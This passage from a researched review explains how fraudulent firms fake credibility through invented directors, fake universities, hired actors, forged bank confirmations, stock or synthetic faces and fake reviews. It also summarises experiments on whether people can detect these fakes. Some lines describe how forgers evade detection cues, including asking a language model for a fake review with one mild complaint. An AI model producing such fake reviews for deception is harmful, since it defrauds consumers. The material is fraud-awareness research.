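Brett and Stuart were afraid of whoever was behind the company, so they sent their findings to all the staff under the name Jane Smith. Ayad replied that the allegations were as shocking to him as to everyone else, and Madbird's website soon disappeared. He later told the BBC that a "couple of points" put to him were true but that most were "absurd and incorrect", and he never explained which were true. An employment tribunal ordered Madbird to pay three former workers £19,000 in total. Ayad was still appealing when the BBC published its account. The order was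 against the company, which he said was insolvent, so the workers might not be paid even if he lost.

### Axact's universities and their accreditors

Axact, a software company in Karachi, invented universities and, to reassure students who checked, the bodies that accredited them. A New York Times investigation, republished by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Pakistani firm is at center of vast fake degree scam* (2015), traced at least 370 websites to the company. They included sites for universities with names such as Barkley and Columbiana, as well as for accreditors, recruitment agencies and a law firm. Aboard the Democracy Train's *Tracking Axact’s Websites*, which reproduces the newspaper's list, also mentions search portals that supported the scheme. A student who checked a university against several other sites could therefore still be reading pages by Axact.

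The professors and students in the promotional videos were actors, and the campuses were stock photographs. Axact, which also sold some real software, employed more than 2,000 people, and its telephone agents worked in shifts around the clock. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Pakistani Man Pleads Guilty In Axact Diploma Mill Scam* (2017), Axact received about 5,000 calls a day at times after 2014.

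An accountant in Abu Dhabi, whom the newspaper called Mohan, paid $3,300 for a business degree and received a cheap tablet computer with no coursework on it. A man claiming to be from the US embassy then phoned to complain that he had no English qualification, and Mohan paid $7,500 for one. He charged another $7,500 to his credit card for a certificate with the signature of the US Secretary of State. Later a different man, posing as a United Arab Emirates official, threatened him with deportation, and he agreed to pay another $18,000. The degree accounted for less than a tenth of the $36,300 he agreed to pay, and most of the rest was for forged official approval of it.

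Many of Axact's customers knew they were buying a worthless degree and wanted it to deceive an employer, so Axact's sales figures don't measure how many people its websites fooled.

The operation was so large that it had to reuse material, and this gave it away. The same actors appeared in videos for different schools, which image generators now make unnecessary. Many sites had identical graphics and blocks of code, and most sent their traffic through the same two servers. Five former employees confirmed that Axact had built many of the sites. Another insider, Yasser Jamshaid, had monitored customers' phone calls and left with records of payments by 22 people. He offered to help them get refunds. Several had learned to distrust such offers and took him for another fraudster, so they turned down their best chance of getting their money back. Mohan accepted and recovered $31,300.

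Axact's lawyers denied everything, and Techdirt's *NYTimes Exposes Giant Fake Diploma Mill Operating Out Of Pakistan* (2015) describes the company threatening its critics with defamation claims, much as Knowles and Hole had done. Pakistani police closed Axact in May 2015. One of its executives, Umair Hamid, kept selling diplomas to Americans and pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in 2017. He had travelled to the United States in 2016 to open a bank account for the payments, apparently because he had to visit a bank in person, although his colleagues could invent universities from Karachi.

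### HyperVerse's hired chief executive

The cryptocurrency investment scheme HyperVerse introduced its chief executive, Steven Reece Lewis, at an online launch in December 2021. He supposedly had degrees from Leeds and Cambridge, had worked at Goldman Sachs and had sold a company to Adobe. Celebrities including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak then sent video messages of support, apparently ordered through Cameo, a service that sells personal greetings.

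Sarah Martin of the Guardian checked this career in January 2024. Neither university had any record of him, nor did Companies House or the American securities regulator (quoted in Daring Fireball, *The CEO of HyperVerse, a Collapsed Crypto Ponzi Scheme, Does Not Appear to Exist*, 2024). Goldman Sachs and Adobe had no evidence of him either. Fortune (2024) noted that he seemed to have no LinkedIn account and that his X account dated from only a month before the launch video.

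Two days after the Guardian's article, a YouTube channel identified the man in the videos as Steve Harrison, an Englishman living in Thailand, according to BehindMLM's *Hyperverse's Steven Reece Lewis outed as Steve Harrison*. He had taken the part as an acting job for $5,000 and a suit, and PC Gamer's *Fake crypto CEO that fronted $1.3 billion rug-pull exposed as jobbing actor* puts the scheme's estimated losses at $1.3 billion. In Protos' *Fake HyperVerse CEO says sorry, claims it was all an act*, Harrison says he never looked up the character he was playing and first read about the character's impressive education in the newspapers.

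A real face on video shows that a person exists, and viewers may then assume that the rest of the biography is true. Each claim about Lewis named an institution that could have denied it, just as the West Middlesex named the Governor of the Bank of England. But the published denials came more than two years after the launch, when the scheme had already collapsed, so they explained the deception to investors too late to prevent it.

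### Wirecard's bank confirmations

Wirecard, a German payments company, deceived people who check documents for a living. It belonged to the DAX, the index of the country's largest listed firms, and its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion that trustees supposedly held for Wirecard at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents showing the balances were fake. The company filed for insolvency a week after EY's refusal.

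A bank's confirmation counts as an independent record only if it comes from the bank. Under auditing standards, auditors should control the exchange themselves so that the client can't alter the request or the reply. The Financial Times reported that for more than three years EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee instead of directly asking a bank in Singapore about deposits there of up to €1 billion. In that sense, even a perfect copy of a bank statement was a self-asserted cue, because it reached the auditor through the party whose honesty was in doubt.

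This is the more dangerous kind of forgery in Fearon's model, because it raises a mimic's chance of passing a check. It also harms people who never see the forged document. Investors who read EY's opinion reasonably assumed that a professional had verified the cash, so they had less reason to look into it themselves.

Like Mackenzie, Wirecard's critics faced legal trouble before they were proved right. In early 2019, the Financial Times reported suspected accounting irregularities at Wirecard. In response, Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned new bets against the company's shares and then filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists.

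### What the cases leave out

All five frauds eventually failed, but the BBC suggests that Madbird might have escaped exposure if its staff had discovered nothing and it had begun to close deals. It would then have become a real agency with a dishonest past, and there would be no case history of it.

It is also hard to tell which cue persuaded people. The West Middlesex offered both a distinguished board and a 6.25 percent rate. Some customers may have trusted the names, while others saw the rate and didn't ask who was offering it. Madbird recruited people who badly needed work and might have accepted the job from an agency with a much plainer website. Victims can describe what impressed them, but they do so after learning which parts were false, and those are naturally the parts they remember.

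These records also overrepresent the checks that journalists use, because journalists wrote or supplied most of the accounts. A saver who asked an awkward question in 1838 and walked away would have left no record, and Francis reports only one such case, a solicitor. Francis also liked a good story. He says the older founder was between sixty and seventy in 1836, but the birth year MoneyWeek gives for Knowles would make him about 54.

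The table lists the cost of the main forgery, where recorded, and the time from the start of the deception to its public exposure.

| Case | Main forged cue | Recorded cost | Check that exposed it | Time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Middlesex | Distinguished directors | £105 and £13 a year for two of the stand-ins | Letters to people whose names the company had used | Up to three years |
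| Madbird | Senior colleagues and past clients | None recorded; photographs and portfolio copied | Street View, then reverse image search | About five months |
| Axact | Universities and their accreditors | Unknown; more than 2,000 employees, not all on the fraud | Shared code and servers, confirmed by former employees | At least eight years |
| HyperVerse | Chief executive | $5,000 and a suit | Enquiries to his supposed universities and employers | About two years |
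| Wirecard | Bank confirmations | Unknown | Enquiries to the banks themselves | More than three years |

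## Studies of which cues people notice and trust

Researchers can avoid the hindsight in victims' accounts by asking people about websites before anything has gone wrong, or by changing one cue at a time and comparing responses.

### What visitors commented on

Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002), in *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, asked 2,684 people to judge live websites. Consumer WebWatch, a project of the non-profit publisher of *Consumer Reports*, commissioned the work. The researchers picked 100 sites, ten in each of ten categories such as finance, news and non-profits. Each participant visited two sites from one category, chose the more credible one and could leave comments about both. Charities recruited the participants and received $5 for each one who finished.

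Coders sorted the 2,440 comments by topic, and one comment could count under several topics. The most common topic was "design look", which came up in 46.1 percent of comments. It covered layout, typography, images and colours. One man preferred a site in "soothing green (sort of like money)" to one in "a jarring purple". A woman complained that another site looked as if boys in a garage had thrown it together.

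The table gives the percentage of comments on six topics that bear on whether an organization is genuine.

| Topic | All sites | Finance | Online shops | Non-profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design look | 46.1 | 54.6 | 46.2 | 39.4 |
| The organization's motives | 15.5 | 21.0 | 19.0 | 20.2 |
| Familiar name or reputation | 14.1 | 21.8 | 25.9 | 12.7 |
| Who runs the site | 8.8 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 28.9 |
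| Customer service | 6.4 | 6.3 | 16.7 | 8.2 |
| Links with other trusted bodies | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 7.2 |

Visitors to finance sites wrote about appearance five times as often as about who ran the site. Identity came up often only for non-profits, where many people wondered what would happen to donated money. Hardly anyone mentioned seals of approval or other borrowed cues, which are included in the bottom row. Fewer than 1 percent of comments referred to a privacy policy, and none discussed whether a site corrected its mistakes.

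The percentages are shares of comments, and some participants left none. Design look was also probably the broadest of the coders' categories, which raised its share. The volunteers spent nearly 20 hours a week online, more than five times the average at the time, and lost nothing if they chose the wrong site. Fogg and colleagues expected design to matter less, but still play a part, for people with a strong personal reason to judge carefully. They did not test whether anyone could tell an honest site from a fraudulent one.

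Some people still decide whether to trust a site by checking its design and grammar, according to *'SSL?! What on earth is that?'* (2024), a study of smartphone browsing. Others ask relatives and friends, or search online.

### What people say matters

In a telephone poll of 1,500 American internet users, conducted for Consumer WebWatch a few months before the Stanford study, people called features such as a privacy policy vital to a site's credibility. They may have answered honestly. The interviewer named the privacy policy and asked how much it mattered, whereas visitors to a live site had to think of it themselves.

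Experts judge websites by different cues than the public does. Stanford, Tauber and colleagues (2002), in *Experts vs. Online Consumers*, asked seven finance experts and eight health experts to judge the same finance and health sites as the public. Only 16.4 percent of the finance experts' comments concerned design, compared with 54.6 percent of the public's. The finance experts commented more often on how much information a site offered (40.3 percent) and on the company's motives (35.8 percent) than on design. The health experts relied most on the reputation of the organization behind the site.

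The same experts then rated how a list of features affects a site's believability, from −3 (much less believable) to +3 (much more believable). The finance experts gave a physical address 2.57 and a privacy policy 2.43, both well above a professional design at 1.71. A forger can add an address and a privacy policy in minutes, so a visitor who followed the experts' ratings would not be much safer than one who judged the site by its design.

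The experts and the public ranked the sites in a similar order, though for different reasons. The correlation between their rankings is about 0.82 for finance and 0.86 for health, where 1 means perfect agreement. The better organizations probably also had better-looking sites, so judging by appearance led the public to similar rankings more quickly. This stops working when a dishonest organization can generate a site that looks just as good.

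The public and the experts disagreed most clearly about ShareBuilder, an online broker that the public ranked third of ten finance sites and the experts ranked joint seventh. One visitor wrote that a "smiling guy in the center" made it look like a bank's advertisement. An expert found the site easy to use but thought it had too little information.

### Prominence and interpretation

B. J. Fogg, who led the Stanford study, reconciles its results with the poll through a theory of how people judge websites. According to Fogg, in *Prominence-Interpretation Theory*, a visitor must first notice a cue and then judge it to be good or bad. Fogg calls the chance of noticing it *prominence* and the judgment *interpretation*, and writes the relationship as

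prominence × interpretation = credibility impact.

If 1 percent of visitors notice a privacy policy and each raises their rating of the site by 2 points, the average rating rises by 0.02. If half of visitors notice a tidy layout and each raises their rating by 1 point, the average rises by 0.5, or 25 times as much. The telephone poll measured only interpretation, which is how people judge a cue once they notice it, because the interviewer had already drawn attention to the policy. The Stanford study mostly measured prominence, which is how likely people are to notice a cue in the first place.

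Fogg thinks a visitor's involvement, meaning their motivation and ability to examine a site closely, may affect prominence more than any other factor. As evidence, he cites a 1999 experiment in which spelling mistakes hurt a page's credibility more among readers who needed the information more. He thinks these readers noticed more of the mistakes. A visitor's culture, knowledge and circumstances affect interpretation. Someone hurrying to book a flight may resent a pop-up advertisement that would interest them on a quiet evening at home.

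The theory also suggests that missing information can protect a forger, because an absent detail is not very prominent. The West Middlesex, for example, advertised all over the country before Peter Mackenzie wrote about its directors' missing addresses.

People can also notice a suspicious detail and still trust the message. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), researchers tracked participants' eyes as they read genuine emails and phishing emails, which impersonate someone else to steal information. About half looked at the links, but they rarely hovered over them to see the real web addresses. Twelve times, participants noted that they did not trust the sender of a phishing email but still rated the email as trustworthy.

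The theory can explain almost any result afterwards, which is a weakness. If a cue has no effect, perhaps nobody noticed it, or perhaps people noticed it but thought it neither good nor bad. To test the theory properly, researchers have to measure attention and trust separately.

### Seals, reviews and contact details

*The influence of trust building user interface elements of web shops* (2016) does measure both. The researchers invented a shop selling MP3 players and showed screenshots of it to 268 people, mostly students at Austrian universities. Each person saw one of five versions, either plain or with one addition: a trust seal, contact details, good reviews or bad reviews. Each person then rated the shop on a seven-point scale.

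Only the seal made a statistically significant difference, raising trust by about 0.6 points, a medium-sized effect. Contact details and reviews did not reliably change people's ratings of the shop, even when the reviews were bad. However, the reviews were about the product, a music player, and shoppers can dislike a product without distrusting the shop that sells it.

The researchers then tracked the eyes of 55 other students as they looked at the same pages. Nobody looked at the seal on the page that listed all the products, and only three people looked at it on the page for a single product. About a quarter looked at the contact details on the listing page, and just over half did on the single-product page. Everyone looked at one or more product ratings on the listing page.

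The cue that raised trust was therefore the one people hardly looked at, which shouldn't happen if a cue works only when someone notices it. The difference in tasks may explain this. The people who rated the shop were told to examine the pages and had unlimited time, while those in the eye-tracking study were choosing a music player and saw the second page for 25 seconds. The seal's effect was also barely statistically significant, so it may have been due to chance. The researchers attribute the weak results to a lack of attention, but that explains only why the other cues failed, not why the seal raised trust.

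Earlier experiments had also disagreed, with some finding that seals raised trust and others finding no effect. Other research suggests that seals help small sellers most and influence new shoppers more, partly replacing experience for them. An invented shop has no customers, so it gains from displaying a seal whether or not the issuer has checked anything, provided that visitors don't look the seal up.

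### Portraits of staff and sellers

Visitors in the Stanford study also praised a "smiling guy" on the site of Schwab, the broker that both the public and the experts ranked first. The portraits on Schwab's and ShareBuilder's sites impressed visitors in the same way, although the experts rated Schwab far higher.

In an earlier experiment, Fogg and other researchers showed readers an article with a formal photograph of its author, a casual one, or none. *Photos Make Websites More Credible* (Meiert, 2007) reproduces the results. On a combined measure of credibility, the article scored 0.60 with the formal photograph, 0.42 with no photograph, and 0.17 with the casual one. The scores for trustworthiness alone were 0.41, 0.17, and −0.17, in the same order. The differences across the three groups were statistically significant on both measures, but this does not establish that the formal photograph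 was better than none.

Formality doesn't always increase trust. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), people who discussed how they spot fake reviews said that casual photographs suggested real use of a product, while studio-quality pictures made them suspect that someone had paid for the review. People apparently expect formal portraits from experts and casual snapshots from customers. Image generators can make both, so a forger can match whichever style visitors expect.

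Participants risk no money when they give ratings, so their ratings may exaggerate how much a portrait matters to someone about to pay. Riegelsberger, Sasse and McCarthy (2003), in *Shiny happy people building trust?*, tested photographs by having 115 participants make decisions that could lose them money. They added pictures of people to 12 existing online shops whose reputations they knew from customer ratings. On average, neither the presence of a photograph nor the trustworthiness of the person in it had a significant effect.

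Photographs made people trust the badly performing shops more and the good ones less, so it became harder to tell them apart. This matters more for fraud than the average, which hid it. For example, if a bad shop's score rises from 3 to 4 out of 10 while a good shop's falls from 8 to 7, the average is still 5.5, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3. *Trust in mediated interactions*, a thesis on trust in online dealings, proposes judging systems by how well they help people decide correctly whom to trust, and criticises research that aims only to raise trust.

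For the University of Mainz study *Images and videos of service employees on digital channels of service firms*, researchers surveyed 3,351 customers of 113 German companies and also ran experiments. They found that pictures and videos of employees made a company's website more attractive and its customers more loyal. The customers in the survey already dealt with these companies and knew they existed. A stranger looking at a fake team page doesn't know whether the company exists, and loyalty to a fraudulent company would only increase the stranger's losses.

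### Faces and track records

Trust games let researchers compare a face with a record of past behaviour. *Cultures of Trust* (Bente, Dratsch and colleagues, 2014) describes a game in which 84 Arab and German players decided whether to buy from a series of sellers. A player who refused kept 35 cents, while one who bought got 50 cents if the seller shipped the goods and nothing if the seller cheated. The players did not know that the sellers were fictitious.

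Each player saw a seller's computer-generated face and a star rating that supposedly recorded how often the seller had shipped goods. Other people had already rated the faces for trustworthiness. On average, players bought from four-star sellers 2.40 times out of three and from three-star sellers 1.40 times. They bought 2.08 times out of three from sellers with trustworthy-looking faces and 1.71 times from sellers with untrustworthy-looking ones.

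So one star mattered nearly three times as much as the face. But a trustworthy-looking face helped sellers with poor records about as much as those with good ones, and it influenced both Arab and German players. A fake firm can generate dozens of synthetic faces and keep the ones that test viewers trust most, whereas an honest firm has to show its actual staff.

Riegelsberger and colleagues found no such effect from the trustworthiness of the person in the photograph. Their participants judged real shops and had all the other details on the shops' pages, while Bente's players had little besides a face and a star rating. A face probably matters most when people know almost nothing else, as is often the case when they first come across a new organization on social media.

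Teubner, Dann and colleagues (2023), in *First vs. Lasting Impressions*, examined how these effects change with experience. They had 144 people play a game modelled on home-sharing websites, half as hosts and half as guests. In each of six rounds, a guest asked to deal with a host and paid a small fee if the host agreed. The host could send the guest up to ten units of money, which the experimenters tripled, and the guest chose how much to send back. The amount sent measured how much the host trusted the guest. Players received about €11 on average at the end.

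Some groups of players could see each other's photographs, some could see star ratings, and others could see both or neither. Starting in the first round, photographs raised the amount hosts sent by about 1.5 units. Ratings had no significant effect at first, because nobody had earned stars yet, but their effect grew by about 0.2 units a round. In groups that could see photographs, trust rose in the early rounds and then fell back.

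The researchers see photographs as a way for newcomers to win trust before they have a record. Photographs can help a mimic in the same way, letting it collect deposits and disappear before its customers learn that a photograph proves little. Ratings would help a mimic less in this game because players earned them one transaction at a time, but on an open website a mimic can write its own ratings.

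### Reviewers' faces and real purchases

*Faces matter* (Huang, Jiao and Jin, 2025) reports a field experiment comparing positive reviews that showed the reviewer's face with positive reviews that showed a default image. The faces raised shoppers' purchase rate by 6.98 percent on average. If that is a relative increase, a shop where 30 of every 1,000 visitors buy something would gain about two more buyers for every 1,000 visitors.

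*Post-experimental survey on possible mechanisms driving the results* (2023), an analysis plan for what appears to be the same project, confirms that customers were randomly assigned to see the faces or not. The difference in sales therefore can't be explained by better products attracting reviewers with portraits. A follow-up survey experiment suggested that shoppers found reviews with faces more trustworthy. The pictures were too small or unclear for people to make out features or expressions, so the presence of a face alone was probably enough.

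Huang and colleagues also found that a personal picture without a face did not explain the effect. Teubner found no significant difference based on how clearly a player's photograph showed the face, which seems to conflict with Huang's result. But only 12 of the 72 photographs lacked a clear view of the face, too few for a convincing comparison.

Trusting reviews with faces may have been reasonable. Huang and colleagues found some evidence that people who upload a picture of their face write more helpful reviews. If so, the portrait worked a little like one of Spence's signals, because careful reviewers were more likely to upload one. Anyone can now put a synthetic portrait beside an invented review, and the more people do so, the less readers can infer about a reviewer from a face.

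Participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* used other cues to spot fake reviews: simple language, excessive detail, emotional tone and whether a review weighed good points against bad ones. They admitted mistaking genuine reviews for fakes, and one remarked that fake reviewers adapt. A fraudster who knows these cues can ask a language model for a short review with one mild complaint.

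### An invented company with real enquiries

Schmitt, Haupenthal and Bin Ahmed (2021), in *Website Design and Trust Elements*, came closest of the experimenters to running a fake organization. They made up a German start-up, SECUPROTECT, that claimed to help customers find security guards, and advertised it on Google for 90 days in 2020. Software randomly showed visitors one of two versions of its website. One had the logos of supposed partner firms, a fake customer testimonial and buttons linking to the founders' LinkedIn profiles, and the other had none of these.

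The fictitious company's site received 456 visits, split almost evenly between the two versions, and visitors spent about half a minute on either one. The version with the extra cues drew 41 clicks on the request button and real requests from five people, while the plain version drew 26 clicks and no requests.

The researchers could not export the raw data and ran no significance tests. If the cues made no difference, a split as uneven as five to none would occur about 6 percent of the time. The experiment also changed all three cues together, so the logos, the testimonial, the founders' profiles or some combination could have prompted the requests. Sending an enquiry is also much less risky than paying a deposit.

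The LinkedIn buttons are the only cue in these experiments that concerns a company's leaders. To test the West Middlesex's method, researchers would have to show investors the same prospectus with different names on the board and compare how much money each version attracted. The closest finding is that finance experts gave their maximum score of 3.00 to a site by a well-respected organization, and a mimic that recruits or invents a distinguished director is trying to gain that kind of respect.

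### What people say, rate and risk

The studies use different measures, which partly explains why they disagree.

| What researchers record | Example | What participants can lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to an interviewer | The 2002 telephone poll | Nothing | The question draws attention to the cue |
| Comments on live sites | Fogg and colleagues | Nothing | People may not mention everything they notice |
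| Ratings of a page | *The influence of trust building user interface elements of web shops* | Nothing | A high rating is not a payment |
| Choices in a game | Bente and colleagues; Teubner and colleagues | A few cents or euros | Players see few cues and cannot investigate |
| Enquiries or purchases | Schmitt and colleagues; Huang and colleagues | Time or money | Behaviour alone does not reveal people's reasons |

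How researchers present a cue can also make it more prominent. For *In Web we trust*, 52 people ranked eight homepages that differed only in their customer service, their testimonials and how they displayed security features. Anyone comparing eight nearly identical pages will soon notice the differences, but a shopper sees only one version and has no reason to wonder how it would look without the testimonial.

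People who need advice for themselves may also be more careful than volunteers. *Please advise*, a study of health and finance websites, recruited "genuine" consumers because much earlier research had used students or artificial tasks. These consumers looked for signs of trustworthiness similar to those experts used, whereas Stanford and colleagues had found a wide gap between experts and the public. The 2002 figures for design may therefore exaggerate how superficially people judge a site when they have a personal interest in the answer. None of the later studies repeats the Stanford count on current websites, so there is no good estimate of how often people would mention design today.

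AI shopping agents show a similar gap between answering a question and doing a task. In *ScamWorld* (2026), agents identified 97 percent of scam websites when researchers asked them directly, but stopped and reported the site in 75 percent of cases when they had a purchase to complete. The instructions differed between the two tests, so the agents may not have recognized the same dangers while shopping.

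In further tests with three AI models, the researchers added a sentence warning that some websites might be scams. The warning raised detection by 25 percentage points and lowered task completion on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible changed detection by only 2 points. If people behave the same way, a warning to check the site will protect them better than a reminder of how much they could lose.

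## Experiments on telling synthetic faces, reviews and text from real ones

A visitor who heeds a warning and closely examines a portrait or testimonial still has to decide whether it is genuine. Researchers usually measure how well people do this by showing them a mix of real and AI-made items, one at a time, and asking whether each is real.

### What 50 percent accuracy means

In a test with ten real portraits and ten synthetic ones, someone who guesses at random will get about 50 percent right. Someone who calls every portrait real, or every portrait fake, will also score 50 percent. Outside the laboratory, however, always answering "real" means accepting every invented director, while always answering "fake" means turning away every honest firm.

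Psychologists distinguish sensitivity, how well a person can tell real items from fakes, from response bias, a tendency to favor one answer. Suppose a viewer sees ten real portraits and ten synthetic ones, and calls eight of each real. She scores 50 percent, with no sensitivity and a strong bias toward "real". On a fake company's team page, where every portrait is synthetic, she would be right only 20 percent of the time.

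A score well below 50 percent means viewers notice a difference between real and synthetic items but misread it. For example, they may take regular facial features as a sign of a real person.

### Synthetic faces

In an early benchmark study, Nightingale and Farid (2022) asked 315 participants to tell real faces from synthetic ones. The participants were right 48.2 percent of the time, according to *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026). Another 223 people rated faces for trustworthiness from 1 to 7 and scored the synthetic ones 7.7 percent higher on average. The synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2, a program that learned to make portraits by training against a second network, which was trained to detect them.

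Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, reanalysed those answers by the race of the face. Participants had called 69.5 percent of the synthetic White faces human, but only 52.2 percent of the real ones. They had called about 51 percent of other faces human, both real and synthetic. About 69 percent of the faces used to train StyleGAN2 were White, which may be why StyleGAN2 made White faces more convincingly.

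Miller and colleagues then tested 124 White Americans on the White faces alone and got much the same result. Participants judged 65.9 percent of the synthetic faces to be real, against 51.1 percent of the real ones. Those who mistook synthetic faces for real ones more often tended to be more confident. A saver who feels sure about a director's portrait may be no safer than one who has doubts, and is less likely to check further.

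Results with newer image generators vary widely. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT made a fictional counterpart for each of 96 real photographs, and viewers scored below chance. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), participants saw each face for under three seconds and got about 65 percent right. Sulimani and colleagues recorded a similar score with grey, closely cropped faces. The highest score was 85 percent, in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026).

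| Study | Source of the fakes | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid | StyleGAN2 | 315 | 48% |
| Miller and colleagues | StyleGAN2, White faces only | 124 | 43% |
| Kramer and colleagues | ChatGPT, then edited by hand | 110 | 43% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly | 172 | 65% |
| Sulimani and colleagues | Generated Photos, a website | 54 | 65% |
| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3 | 1,664 | 85% |

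### Why the results for faces disagree

The gap between 43 and 85 percent is surprising because both studies started from the same public collection of photographs and used ChatGPT. One difference is that Kramer and colleagues adjusted the colour, brightness, contrast and blur of each fake to match the real photograph. Kim and Kim kept the "painting-like" look that the generators produced, and it was among the clues their participants mentioned most. Phone users who relied on skin and surface texture scored about four points higher than those who didn't. Kramer and colleagues' editing may have removed these clues.

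Other differences could also have contributed. Kim and Kim's participants first practised on four portraits with feedback, and people who choose to take a public online test may be unusually interested in the subject. The two teams also seem to have used different image generators within ChatGPT. No experiment here isolates the effect of the editing. But Kramer and colleagues did their editing with ordinary image software, which a forger could also use, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to what a careful forger can achieve.

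Ability also varies a good deal with age. In a follow-up that reuses the same human results, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report accuracy of 88.5 percent for people in their twenties and 65.9 percent for people in their sixties. Accuracy fell faster with age on phones than on computers. An older person who reads about an investment on a phone may therefore do much worse than the average suggests.

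It is unclear how much looking longer helps. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants averaged 54 percent accuracy and needed more than ten seconds to do meaningfully better than chance. Ivory's participants did better than that in less than three seconds, though with different pictures.

Averages also understate how convincing the best fakes are, and a forger would keep those. Miller and colleagues found that 93 percent of viewers thought one synthetic face was human, and the three faces most often judged human were all synthetic.

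### Training and expert observers

If ordinary viewers are poor at spotting synthetic faces, a platform might train its reviewers or hire super-recognizers, people who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching faces. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested both ideas with portraits from StyleGAN3, a successor to StyleGAN2. Without training, super-recognizers caught 41 percent of the fakes, while two groups with ordinary ability caught about 30 percent.

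Other participants first had about five minutes of training. They saw flaws that image generators sometimes leave, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and then practised with feedback. After training, super-recognizers caught 64 percent of the fakes and ordinary participants caught 51 percent.

Some of that improvement came from participants becoming more willing to answer "fake", which also leads people to doubt real portraits. After Gray and colleagues allowed for this, training had brought ordinary participants only from below chance to about chance, while trained super-recognizers did clearly better than chance. A platform could therefore benefit from employing trained super-recognizers, but the training works only on portraits that contain flaws, and a forger can use the same training to find and discard those portraits first.

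### Reviews and other text

Readers have even fewer cues for judging written testimonials. In an experiment reported in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), 288 adults in the United Kingdom read 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Amazon customers had written half of the reviews, and ChatGPT had written the rest, with instructions to vary the length, keep a casual tone and include occasional typos.

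Participants judged 50.8 percent of the reviews correctly. They called 65.8 percent of the real reviews real, but also 64.2 percent of the fakes, so they were clearly biased toward answering "real" and could barely tell the two apart. Their confidence averaged 67 out of 100. Higher accuracy was not associated with confidence, time spent on a review or familiarity with language models.

Participants' judgments depended heavily on the star rating. When a review gave a high rating, they were better at catching fakes but worse at recognizing real reviews, which suggests that they distrusted praise whoever wrote it. Company testimonials are nearly always full of praise, so visitors may discount them, which would hurt honest firms as much as forgers.

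Meng and colleagues gave the same reviews to seven language models from early 2025, which scored between 36 and 50 percent. The models caught only 9 percent of the fakes, while the human participants caught 36 percent. The version of ChatGPT that had written the fakes caught about 1 percent of them. The test used only 25 fakes, all from one model. Most of the reviews were very short, so detection might be easier with the text of a whole website.

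Longer texts contain more clues, but people may misread those too. Meng and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which people took contractions, first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author. The Stanford guidelines advise mentioning family in staff biographies, so a forger who follows that advice also makes machine-written biographies look more human. According to *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a large study across several countries found that people were often no better than chance at identifying AI-generated text, images and audio.

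### Cloned voices and video

A mimic who has persuaded a customer with a website may follow up with a phone call. Ivory and colleagues also tested the participants from their face experiment on voices, using short recordings of real people and of clones made with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice service. Participants got 54 percent right, slightly better than chance and well below their score for faces. People who did well on faces were not reliably better at voices. Participants' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right about faces, but not about voices.

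*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that cloned voices, unlike some synthetic faces, were not yet more convincing than real ones. A forger hardly needs them to be, since a clone only has to pass for an ordinary caller.

These participants heard strangers, but an employee who gets a call from a supposed chief executive may know the real one's voice. That could help her notice a poor clone or make a good one more persuasive. With pictures, familiarity seems to offer little protection. Kramer and colleagues also had ChatGPT make images of celebrities, and viewers could not tell those from real photographs either. Such images make it easier to forge a borrowed cue such as a famous director.

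The results are similar for deepfakes, which are videos that software has altered or generated. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of research on where people look, describes a study in which viewers judged real videos most accurately, easy deepfakes less accurately and difficult ones least accurately. Kim and Kim cite a 2021 experiment in which neither greater awareness nor a financial reward helped people detect deepfakes. Gray and colleagues mention another experiment in which super-recognizers did no better than anyone else.

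None of these figures measures how often people detect a fake executive on a live video call. Someone on a call can ask an unexpected question, which isn't possible with a recorded clip, but they may also be in a hurry and afraid of offending their boss.

### Whether people are suspicious at all

Everyone in these experiments knew that some of the items were fake. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* tested what happens when people have no such warning. It asked 647 Americans to imagine an email from someone called Alex, which was a thank-you letter from a friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all the emails, but participants received different information about the source. They then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, trustworthiness and intelligence.

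| What participants learned about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it without AI | 0.39 |
| Alex may or may not have used AI | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

The scores are standardized, and a higher score means a better impression. People told nothing about the email's origin liked Alex as much as those told that Alex had written every word. Yet 46 percent of the participants said they had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks.

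The third row shows how much suspicion a reminder produced. If people who are unsure take an average of the two certain cases, weighted by how likely they think each one is, then their implied belief that AI wrote the email is

(0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.2.

Participants who read that Alex might have used AI apparently still thought there was only about a one in five chance that Alex had. The same calculation gives a probability of about zero for participants who learned nothing.

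The reminder lowered participants' opinion of Alex, even though it included nothing specific to Alex. A general warning about AI-written messages may likewise make people think less of honest senders, whether or not it helps people avoid dishonest ones.

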